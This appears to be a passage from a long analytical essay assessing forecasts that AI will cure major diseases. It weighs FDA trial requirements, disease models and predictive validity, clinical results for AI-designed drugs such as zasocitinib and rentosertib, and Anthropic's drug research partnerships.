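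Regulators could perhaps save about three years per drug without lowering the standard of proof very far. Instant reviews would save one year, dropping unnecessary manufacturing data would save up to a year, and expediting cancer drugs seems to save 1.4 years. This estimate is generous, since not every company submits too much data and expedited drugs already get quicker reviews. Cutting three years from Narasimhan's average of 12 would make development about a third faster.

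### How much proof is enough?

To save much more time, regulators would have to let companies sell drugs without showing that they work. Until 1962, American law required companies to show only that a drug was safe, so drugs reached patients sooner than they would under today's rules. After Congress changed the law, the FDA checked the drugs it had approved under the old one. By 1984 it had ruled on most of about 3,400 products and found that 1,051 of them, about three in ten, were not effective for their stated uses.

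Nobody in this dispute proposes returning to those rules. Prasad and Makary argue that biology has advanced enough for other evidence to replace a second trial. Teslo also thinks reform could make trials faster and more numerous. Emilia Javorsky, a physician interviewed in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, sees regulation and incentives as limits on progress. Amodei seems to share this view of regulation, since he thinks regulators were slow to approve the COVID-19 vaccines.

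Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the reformers' best example. The FDA approved it on the basis of blood counts, a surrogate endpoint, less than three years after the first patient took it. Deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that, as Prasad and Makary put it, "you can see the effect from space". A second trial would only have delayed a drug that turned a deadly cancer into a condition people live with for decades.

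The case for two trials is that a useless drug can look effective by chance. The probability of this is about 2.5% in one trial, or 250 in 10,000, and 2.5% of 2.5% in two independent trials, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary give these figures but say they matter less now that companies know more about their drugs before testing them.

How much the second trial matters depends on how many of the drugs work. The table shows results for 1,000 imaginary drugs if each trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time and the FDA has no other evidence.

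| Drugs that work | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 2 | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs work, the second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but also blocks 45 good ones, so requiring only one trial looks sensible. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs approved after one trial are useless. About 58% of Phase 3 trials succeed, which suggests the first two rows are closer to reality. AI would strengthen the case for one trial if it made better candidates, but weaken it if it mostly gave companies more candidates that were unlikely to work.

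The calculation leaves out trials that measure the wrong thing or go wrong for other reasons, as happened with Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, mainly because of one trial in which the share of women who gave birth before 37 weeks fell from 55% to 37%. Early birth was a surrogate for the outcome that mattered, the babies' health. In 2019 a second trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. About 11% of women in both the drug and placebo groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the drug group were no healthier. The FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023, so doctors could prescribe an ineffective drug for 12 years.

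Prasad and Makary could fairly reply that the first Makena trial had a visible flaw, since the placebo group had far more premature births than the researchers had expected. They argue that reviewers should spend their time checking one trial thoroughly, and they point out that the FDA also approved ineffective drugs when it asked for two. But it took a second trial to settle whether Makena worked. If companies run a second trial only after approval, the FDA must make sure they finish it and must act quickly on the result.

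The risk is greater for drugs that millions of healthy people might take. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes an analyst who warned that even a large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol. A drug that prevents heart disease would raise the same problem.

Companies also have to guess which rules will apply when their trials end. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that the way Prasad and Makary announced the one-trial policy "seriously dilutes predictability". Both men have since left their posts, and the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In early December the government announced that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner, RAPS reported. Perrone's sources say Brenner had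 earlier declined to take responsibility for approving voucher drugs after looking into the legal implications. A company starting a ten-year programme now can't safely count on a one-month review or a single pivotal trial.

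## Is too little known about human biology?

Faster trials and lighter rules help only if researchers have a treatment worth testing. Several of Amodei's critics doubt that scientists understand the body well enough to find one in time. In the post that Marcus reproduced, Rich Law wrote that data exist for "<1% of biology". The same day, Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page". Narasimhan's estimate was 5%.

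Nobody has measured these percentages, and it's hard to see how anyone could without a list of everything there is to know. They also don't show how much knowledge a cure requires. In Lubroth's 2026 interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, a drug industry analyst, points out that scientists' explanation of how lithium works has changed during his career, but lithium has kept working. Narasimhan's reasoning is more useful than the number. According to ynet, he said that people understand a much larger share of programming and language than of the body, so AI models can learn and predict those two much better.

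Ricks had made a similar comparison in a podcast interview that Angelo (2026) reported in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*. He said general AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because developers train them on human language. He estimated that protein structure, which AI predicts well, makes up perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, and he expected progress to come from many models, each trained for one kind of prediction.

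That was in March 2026, and the distinction between general and narrow models has since become less important. In August, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude used specialised models and research tools to design new proteins that bind to several targets, according to 凤凰网's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026). A language model can therefore make up for some of its weaknesses by using narrow models. But someone still has to train those models, and the data to do so may not exist for most of the other 999 problems.

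In August, The Information also collected doubts from scientists, including Topol, who said that even diseases simpler than cancer, such as diabetes and Alzheimer's, remain uncured years after AI arrived, as the Greek site Techmaniacs reported in *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;* (2026). Techmaniacs added that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has not led to a single treatment. The lack of a treatment so far is weak evidence about the next ten years, because DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins in 2021, and a drug project that began that year would normally finish around 2033.

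### More intelligence or more data?

Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, makes the fullest case that medicine is not short of intelligence. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and wrote the essay partly to challenge the main justification for that race. She argues that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can supply with laboratories. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet cancer deaths and drug approvals have hardly improved.

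The evidence for this is mixed. The claim that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days was a projection from 2011, and taken literally it would mean that knowledge grows 32-fold every year. The number of published papers is also a poor measure of intelligence. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, and the FDA now approves about twice as many new drugs a year as it did in the 2000s. But progress has been very uneven. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed Javorsky's father, was 20% when she looked it up after his diagnosis and 21.9% fourteen years later.

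Her argument about data is stronger. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a standard format. An August 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that there is "no Cancer Data Bank". AlphaFold's developers also knew exactly what a correct answer looked like and could check it. A cancer treatment could be a small molecule, an antibody or a living cell, and researchers may wait years to find out whether it works.

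Much of the existing data is poor. In a summary of her essay, Javorsky writes that American hospitals designed their electronic records for billing rather than research, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. A 2023 review, *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, gives a range of 75 to 90% for laboratory results in prominent journals. An AI trained on those papers would learn many false results. It could learn to spot some of the false results by noticing, for example, small samples or conflicting findings, but it couldn't recover measurements that nobody made.

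Javorsky also argues that AI can't work out biology from basic laws, as it might in physics. She writes that computers covering the whole Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. That rules out a simulation of every atom, but researchers may not need one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating each step of its folding. It could do this because it had plenty of examples to learn from, so this approach also depends on having enough data.

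Javorsky's other obstacles are rules and money. The FDA usually judges a drug by its average effect, so a medicine that works very well in 30% of patients may fail its trial. Companies may also abandon a good drug because it won't make enough money. Her example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020 but patients still can't get. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, which makes them unprofitable. However, six years is not long for a new drug to reach patients, so halicin might be unavailable even if antibiotics made money.

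Marcus agrees with much of this, but he writes in *F Cancer*, his response to Javorsky, that she underrates the need for better algorithms. He thinks beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology, as well as changes in how companies develop drugs. If he is right, a certain kind of intelligence is still scarce. Marcus doubts that such AI is close, while Amodei expects it within a year or two, so they disagree partly about computers rather than medicine.

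### What a slightly better test is worth

Scannell's work provides figures for this argument. In 2012 he coined the term "Eroom's law" (from Moore's law, about ever cheaper computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards) for the decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending. Adjusted for inflation, that number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall, and has stayed about flat since.

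Research tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year, and that testing them against a protein became ten times cheaper. Amodei gives genome sequencing as an example of a discovery that drives progress. Anyone who expects AI to transform drug development should be able to explain why it will do so when these tools did not.

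The tools may have helped more than Eroom's law suggests, because other things made drugs more expensive to develop. Regulators became more cautious, companies spent too freely, and each new drug had to compete with a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. But Scannell and Bosley offer another explanation, that scientists became much faster at running tests that don't predict well what happens in patients.

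Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a series of decisions based on imperfect tests. A company scores each candidate drug on a test, such as how far it shrinks tumours in mice, and keeps the ones that score best. The test's predictive validity is how closely that ranking would match the ranking by results in patients, given large enough samples. They measure it as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if the test is no better than choosing at random.

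Suppose the test scores and the results in patients both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. For a candidate with a test score of *y*:

expected result in patients = ρ × *y*

The actual result varies around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The company can find better drugs by screening more compounds, which raises the best score, or by using a better test, which raises ρ. The best of 10,000 compounds typically scores about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Screening 100 times as many compounds therefore raises the expected result by about 26%, nearly the same as the 25% gain from raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5.

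The table shows the chance that the top-scoring compound would succeed in patients, assuming that 1 in every 1,000 compounds would. It uses a simplified version of the model, with one test and one winner.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 29% | 42% |

With 10,000 compounds, the better test raises the chance of success from 5% to 9%. To do as well with the old test, the company would have to screen several hundred thousand compounds. Scannell and Bosley likewise found with their fuller model that, when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in predictive validity can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in how many compounds a company can screen.

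A drug also has to pass several tests, so the effects of better decisions multiply. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and each of three stages lets through 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Each stage makes the ratio of good to bad six times higher, so about 18% of the candidates that survive all three are good. If each stage let through only 5% of the bad ones, that share would be 63%.

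This explains why Scannell worries about AI trained on data from poor disease models, which he says "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He accuses some of the first AI drug companies of this mistake, because they chose tests that were easy to automate over ones that resembled human disease. He is enthusiastic about companies that find a good test first and then use AI to run it at scale. In the table, running a million compounds through a test with a validity of 0.5 gives a 23% chance, almost five times the company's starting chance.

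The critics' point also shows where a tenfold gain might come from. About nine in ten drugs now fail in human trials, so companies that could perfectly predict results in patients would get about ten times as many medicines from the same number of trials. Nobody expects perfect prediction, but no other single improvement could raise the output of today's trials as much.

Better disease models are rare partly because few people have a reason to build them. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they know their models are poor. But if a company paid for a better one, competitors could start making drugs against the same target as soon as the company published early results in patients. University scientists gain more from an exciting result that turns out to be false than from years spent checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as people do. AI could make such checking much cheaper, but companies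 would still have trouble profiting from it.

### How the four diseases compare

How much scientists know, and how well their models work, varies a great deal among the diseases in the roadshow statement:

| Disease | Causes | Laboratory models | Early signs in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Main risk factors well established | Fairly good for clogged arteries | Cholesterol and blood pressure change within weeks |
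| Cancer | Many harmful mutations identified; how it spreads is much less clear | Poor for most tumours | Tumours shrink within months, but patients may not live longer |
| Alzheimer's | Two abnormal proteins and several risk genes identified; what drives the damage is disputed | Usually misleading | Scans show amyloid falling, but memory may barely benefit |
| Mental illness | Both genes and circumstances matter; mechanisms mostly unknown | Very poor | Patients often feel a change within weeks |

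Heart disease fits the critics' argument least well. A study of heart attacks in 52 countries, published in 2004, linked about 90% of them to nine risk factors, including smoking, high blood pressure and unhealthy levels of blood fats. Human genetics has also given researchers a better guide than mice. Some people are born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene, which gives them low cholesterol and a much lower risk of heart disease. Scientists linked the gene to cholesterol in 2003, and the FDA approved the first two drugs that block its protein in 2015. Many heart attacks happen because people don't get, or don't take, existing treatments. More knowledge of biology would help with the rest of heart disease, especially heart failure, in which the muscle is already damaged.

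Cancer is harder. Marcus objected to the roadshow statement because "cancer is more than one thing", and Transformer counts over 200 kinds. That number alone does not refute Amodei's argument, because millions of AI workers could study them all at once. Some drugs also work against several cancers. In 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, for any solid tumour with a particular genetic feature, wherever in the body it started.

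A bigger problem is that the cells in each tumour carry different mutations, so a drug may kill most of them and leave a few resistant ones to grow back. Doctors take a biopsy to see why a drug stopped working, but it shows only some of the cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it. Better measurement has so far made cancer look more complicated. Javorsky notes that a well-known list of the traits cancers share grew from six to at least 14 between 2000 and 2022.

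Mice are a poor substitute for patients. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that scientists can cure many cancers in mice. More than 90% of those treatments don't help people, or 97% according to her summary. One reason is that researchers often implant human tumours in mice bred without a working immune system, so that the mice don't reject the tumours. Tests in these mice can't show how a patient's immune system would respond.

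Researchers studying Alzheimer's can't safely take samples from a living patient's brain, and mice don't naturally get the disease, so researchers give mice mutated human genes from rare inherited forms of it. The mice then develop clumps of amyloid but usually lose few brain cells, whereas patients lose many. A drug can therefore clear amyloid and restore a mouse's memory without helping a person nearly as much. Scannell says models of diseases that destroy brain cells are "typically wrong".

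Scannell thinks there may be a way around this. His company, Etheros, is developing compounds that protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs. The animals had different kinds of damage, from spinal injuries to ordinary ageing. If each model is wrong for a different reason, a drug that works in all of them is more likely to work in people. The reasoning is sound, but he has a financial interest in it, and all these animals could still differ from people in the same way.

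Amodei's predictions about mental illness drew the sharpest disbelief, which the limited knowledge of these conditions helps to explain. Doctors diagnose depression and schizophrenia from what patients say and do, because no blood test or scan can diagnose them. Two people with the same diagnosis may have different underlying problems. Geneticists have linked nearly 300 regions of the genome to schizophrenia, but most have a tiny effect, so none is an obvious drug target. Animal research is also limited, because scientists can't tell whether a mouse hears voices. One common test of antidepressants measures how long a rodent swims before it gives up and floats, which may have little to do with human despair.

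Scannell adds that many psychiatric drugs act on several receptors at once, and that when he last looked, there was no easy way to predict a drug's effect on people from the receptors it binds to. Doctors discovered the first antipsychotics and antidepressants largely by noticing the drugs' effects on patients. Because patients often respond within weeks, this method could work again, and AI might help by finding patterns in how thousands of people respond. This approach would be more likely to produce improved treatments than cures.

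Amodei's essay is more cautious about curing mental illness than the roadshow statement. He wrote in 2024 that most mental illness can "probably" be cured, but called this a guess and said he was no expert in psychiatric disease. He expected the answer to combine drugs, better ways to measure and change brain activity, computer models of the brain and behavioural treatment. Picazo's objection that mental illness doesn't work that way is partly right, since a drug can't remove poverty or an abusive partner. But drugs prevent many heart attacks even though people's circumstances also contribute to heart disease. The main obstacle is that scientists don't know what to change in the brain.

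Topol and Javorsky make the same historical argument. Javorsky says medicine has cured infections and made progress with some genetic diseases, but has never cured a complex chronic disease. But stomach ulcers once looked like such a disease. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stress, diet and excess acid, and many patients took medicine for years. In the 1980s, two Australian doctors showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and a short course of antibiotics now cures them. Some diseases look complex only because nobody has found the cause. This is probably not true of cancer as a whole, but it could be true of some cancers or mental illnesses.

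### Could AI produce the missing knowledge?

Amodei expects powerful AI to invent new ways to measure things, so he can treat gaps in knowledge as a problem for AI to solve rather than a reason to think it will fail. In Transformer, an imaginary enthusiast argues similarly that billions of superintelligent systems with robot laboratories would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and find patterns in forgotten data.

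Transformer argues that AI can't learn from something nobody has measured, and that some measurements are slow no matter how clever the experimenter is. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the magazine that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. He also said that industrial robots still struggle with biology experiments, which involve many small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence and better hardware could make automated laboratories more realistic, but Transformer expects it to be years, if not decades, before robots can handle a wriggling mouse pup.

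This limits what AI can do by 2036 more than what it can do eventually. The UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, with scans and thousands of measurements, and Javorsky says researchers have used AI on its data to predict Alzheimer's up to ten years early. AI can use such records immediately because the data has already been collected. But if scientists started a similar project in 2027 to track how depression develops, they would have only nine years of data by 2036.

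Evidence already supports some parts of Amodei's reply. AI predicts well where large, clean data sets exist, as with protein structures. It also does well with medical images, and 凤凰网 cites a 2025 study in which 723 of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA were for radiology. Javorsky, despite her doubts about superintelligence, says AI is doing "a great job" of predicting which compounds will be toxic, because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects. Claude's protein designs show that a general model can plan and run part of a laboratory project. According to ynet, Narasimhan says AI is cutting up to two years from an early, usually four-year stage of Novartis's drug discovery.

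Other work shows that scientists can build better disease models in a reasonable time. Emulate, a company that Scannell has worked with, grows human liver cells on small chips with channels for fluid. In 2022 its researchers reported that, in a test of 27 drugs, the chips identified 87% of those that had damaged patients' livers and raised no false alarms. The chips test for harm rather than benefit, and people designed them, but a powerful AI could presumably design such models too.

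Companies are also trying to collect the missing data. Jory Bell, an investor in AI-driven biology, told Transformer that he now favours firms with a new way to produce data where none exists. Such firms can run experiments on hundreds of tissue samples at once. Scannell mentions several companies that start from human data. One is Noetik, where Mahajan works, and Scannell advises some of the others.

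Nobody has yet shown that an AI-designed model can predict much better than existing models whether a drug will help patients with one of the four diseases, which is the part that matters most for the roadshow statement. Proving it would also be slow. To show that a test's validity is 0.5 rather than 0.4, with the error risks that clinical trials commonly accept, researchers would have to compare its predictions with patients' results for about 670 drugs. For cancer, they could use past trials, because companies have tested thousands of drugs. For Alzheimer's, the study of trial designs described earlier covered only 203 trials over more than 30 years, and most of those drugs failed. Even if an AI built an excellent model of Alzheimer's by 2030, researchers might not be able to tell that it was excellent until they had tried its drugs on patients.

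## What have medicines designed with AI achieved so far?

Jeff Leiden based his dismissal of the prediction of near-universal cures as "complete BS" on a test by Vertex. In an interview before Anthropic released its roadshow video, he said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on a data set of 10,000 drug compounds and none had produced a working drug. According to 金融界, he added that AI doesn't work at all on its own and that, in Vertex's experience, the companies claiming otherwise could not make it work.

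Leiden was speaking from experience, but outsiders can't judge how hard the test was. Ramesh, 金融界 and 东方财富网 all reported the test without saying when Vertex ran it, which software the companies used or which diseases they worked on. A company taking part in 2019 would have had much weaker tools than one taking part in 2026. "Working drug" is also unclear, because it could mean a compound worth developing or a medicine that helps patients, which takes years of trials to establish.

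The data set may not have contained a good drug. If one compound in 1,000 would make a good medicine, 10,000 compounds include about ten. If only one in 100,000 would, there is a 90% chance that the set contains none, in which case all 50 companies would have failed however good their software was. A flaw in Vertex's data would also have misled all of them. Vertex could settle much of this by adding some compounds whose effects in patients it already knows and repeating the test with current models. Even then, the test would measure AI working alone, whereas the Nasdaq forecast is about AI working with people.

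Leiden (2026) wrote in *Vertex’s executive chairman* (Fortune, 22 November) that two decades of research on 20 programmes had given his company, Vertex, one breakthrough product, which a competitor's better drug made obsolete after two and a half years. (The product was telaprevir, a hepatitis C drug that the FDA approved in 2011.) Vertex's scientists could make drugs that hit their targets, but they had chosen the wrong targets. The company then limited itself to diseases in which genetics or existing drugs had already shown that a target matters. The article's headline gives Vertex's success rate in trials as over 70%, compared with 10 to 20% for the industry.

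The 70% is the company's own figure, and Vertex is best known for treating cystic fibrosis, which is caused by faults in a single gene. Few companies could copy its method in Alzheimer's or depression, where validated targets are scarce. But if Leiden is right about targets, AI would have to help choose them, because software that searches for better compounds can't solve the main problem.

### The most advanced drugs

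The FDA has not yet approved a drug designed with AI. The agency doesn't record whether a company used AI, so any count of these drugs depends on how they are defined. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, cites an analysis that found 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. Other trackers count more than 173 programmes.

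These are the best-known treatments that have reached Phase 3:

| Treatment | Disease | What AI or related software did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | Helped design the molecule | Under FDA review |
| Intismeran (Merck and Moderna) | Melanoma | Chooses tumour targets for each patient | Phase 3 trial met its goals |
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Engineered the antibody | Phase 3 began in December 2025 |
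| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung fibrosis | Proposed the target and the molecule | Phase 3 registered in July 2026 |

Zasocitinib could be the first medicine designed with AI to win approval. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive the inflammation in psoriasis. A Phase 3 trial compared it with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an older drug that blocks the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, versus 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. Stein Gold, who led the trial, thinks zasocitinib did better because it is more selective and blocks the inflammatory signal for longer. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

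This is good evidence that software can help chemists make a better molecule. But whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its designers relied heavily on physics-based software that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) covered the result as a contest between two companies' drugs. Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients, so nobody needed AI to find the target. The same is true of GB-0895, because doctors have used another antibody against its target since 2021.

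Intismeran is the only one of the four aimed at a disease mentioned in the roadshow statement. Researchers sequence a patient's tumour, an algorithm picks the mutations that the immune system is most likely to recognise, and Moderna makes an mRNA treatment for that patient based on them. Patients take it with the existing drug pembrolizumab. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, called it perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but described it as a way to make decisions about individuals rather than develop drugs wholesale. That distinction matters little to patients. If regulators approve intismeran, AI will have contributed to an advance in cancer treatment, though not to a general cure.

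### Rentosertib

Rentosertib comes closest to what Amodei has in mind, because Insilico credits its software with finding both a new target and a new molecule in under 18 months. The drug blocks TNIK, an enzyme that promotes scarring. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Most patients die within a few years of diagnosis.

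In the Phase 2a trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting the drug. The main endpoint was safety. In each drug group, between 72% and 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% in the placebo group. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

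The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Untreated patients typically lose around 200 millilitres a year, so the difference of 119 millilitres between the groups would be valuable if it lasted.

With so few patients, however, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for placebo. Combining them gives a difference between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres, so the drug may work very well, or the result may be mostly luck. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Cossed Wires*, used the drug as an example of AI producing new treatments faster, but although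 it is promising, it isn't a treatment yet.

The Phase 3 trial should settle most of this. Insilico expects to start it on 30 August 2026, enrol about 320 patients and treat each of them for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes the usual 16 months, the last patient will finish around the end of 2028, and approval could follow in about 2030. That would be roughly eight years after the first volunteers took the drug, about as long as an ordinary medicine takes. AI seems to have saved Insilico time before the human trials but not during them.

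### Drugs that failed

Other companies have also reached human trials quickly. DSP-1181, designed to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first widely recognised AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Its early research took less than a year, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years, but its developers dropped it in 2022.

Companies have stopped AI drugs for the same reasons as other drugs. These examples come from IntuitionLabs:

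- **No clear benefit.** BenevolentAI tested an eczema drug in 91 adults. It was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough.
- **Harm.** Schrödinger halted a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.
- **A change of priorities.** Recursion dropped three programmes in May 2025. One was for malformed blood vessels in the brain, which had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo.

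Verge Genomics used AI to look for a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, lists the company's drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. In the trial, a blood protein that signals nerve damage rose, although the researchers had expected it to fall. AI had helped to pick the approach, so this failure is closer to the problem Leiden described than a failure caused by a badly designed molecule would be.

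Researchers have to compare success rates to find out whether drugs designed with AI do worse than others. About nine in ten of all drug candidates fail in human trials, so a list of failed AI drugs is not enough to show it.

### Success rates by phase

The best-known comparison is a 2024 analysis from the Boston Consulting Group. Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* presented it as an intriguing sign for the future. The table compares the Boston Consulting Group's results with success rates for the whole industry from 2011 to 2020.

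| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | All drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | About 40% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Too few results | 58% |

The Phase 2 figure is based on only ten drugs, four of which succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The paper on rentosertib, whose authors had good reason to be optimistic, stated that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

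The Phase 1 rate looks much better, but Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a sugar pill would almost always pass it and then fail in Phase 2. A high pass rate may mean that AI is good at avoiding toxic molecules. It may also mean that AI companies choose familiar targets whose risks are already known, or that they are slower to give up on a drug when investors are waiting for results.

A higher Phase 1 success rate also does little to reduce the number of later trials, which take the most time and money. At the industry's success rates, companies need to test about 13 drugs in Phase 1 and six or seven in Phase 2 for each one approved. If the Phase 1 success rate rose to 88%, they would need only seven or eight drugs in Phase 1, but the same number in Phase 2. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would halve the number needed in Phase 2 to about three.

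A paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by Andreas Bender, came to a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, explained in *AI in Drug R&D* that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, would help most. Much AI work instead concerns finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for that are plentiful. Binding is only one of the things a drug has to do, and although databases already hold more than a million molecules that bind to a target, companies have brought only a few thousand drugs to market.

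Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, compares the results to well-made keys for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved only 37 targets. Koller expects AI to transform health eventually, but says that people don't yet understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures in existing knowledge. Her warning is more credible because her own company relies on AI, though it also supports the case for insitro's approach of collecting new human data.

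### Anthropic's partnerships and drug programmes

Anthropic has begun to work on drugs itself. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own research on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Most of the work is preclinical. 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, gave the main results:

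| Partner | Result with Claude | Possible contribution to a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Generate:Biomedicines | A shorter genetic instruction made immune cells produce about ten times as many receptors | Engineered immune cells that work against solid tumours |
| Divergence Labs | About 35,000 antibody designs in a month; in early tests, three beat the standard drug at stripping an allergy antibody from immune cells | Starting points for a food allergy drug |
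| BigHat Biosciences | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best bound over ten times more tightly | More potent and stable drug candidates |
| Enveda | Review of 1,061 pages took under 3 hours instead of over 25 | Less time spent on manufacturing documents |
| The Column Group | Assessment of 45 pairs of target and disease | Better choice of targets, if the assessments prove right |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | A first analysis of trial options from one prompt, instead of days of work | Faster and perhaps better trial planning |

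The Enveda result is the easiest to check. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in the documents, plus seven they had missed. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that normally takes about three months. At BigHat, Claude and the researchers changed the measurements and the test plan partway through, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from Claude. The work with The Column Group addresses the choice of target, which Leiden and Koller consider the main problem, but nobody will know for years whether those 45 assessments were good.

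Anthropic's muscular dystrophy research came from Mithril Medicine, a company whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He used Claude to manage contracts, shipping and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he took a treatment for one form of the disease from an idea to encouraging early results in mice. Anthropic bought the company and says human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. If the trials took the usual eight years, approval would come around the end of 2036, just after the roadshow deadline. A drug for a rare and severe disease could well be approved sooner.

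One person doing the work of a small company is an example of how AI could raise throughput, because many more founders could afford to test an idea. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reported that Anthropic is choosing diseases that drug makers consider unprofitable. Patients with those diseases could benefit a great deal even if the larger forecast fails. Anthropic and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its life sciences work, also have the wider aim of making all of research and development ten times faster, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

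### Anthropic's laboratory discoveries

Anthropic has also reported results in basic biology. In the protein design experiment mentioned earlier, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the companies found binders for 14 of the targets. For at least six targets, a binder was strong enough to be of therapeutic interest, and for at least four, Claude's best design bound at least as strongly as any previously reported binder. This is Anthropic's firmest laboratory result because outside companies did the testing. It is also in the part of drug discovery where AI was already strongest.

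On 23 September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Of all Anthropic's results, this is the most like the major discoveries in Amodei's essay, since a new editing tool could help thousands of scientists. But researchers first have to show that it works in human cells, cuts where they want and does little damage elsewhere.

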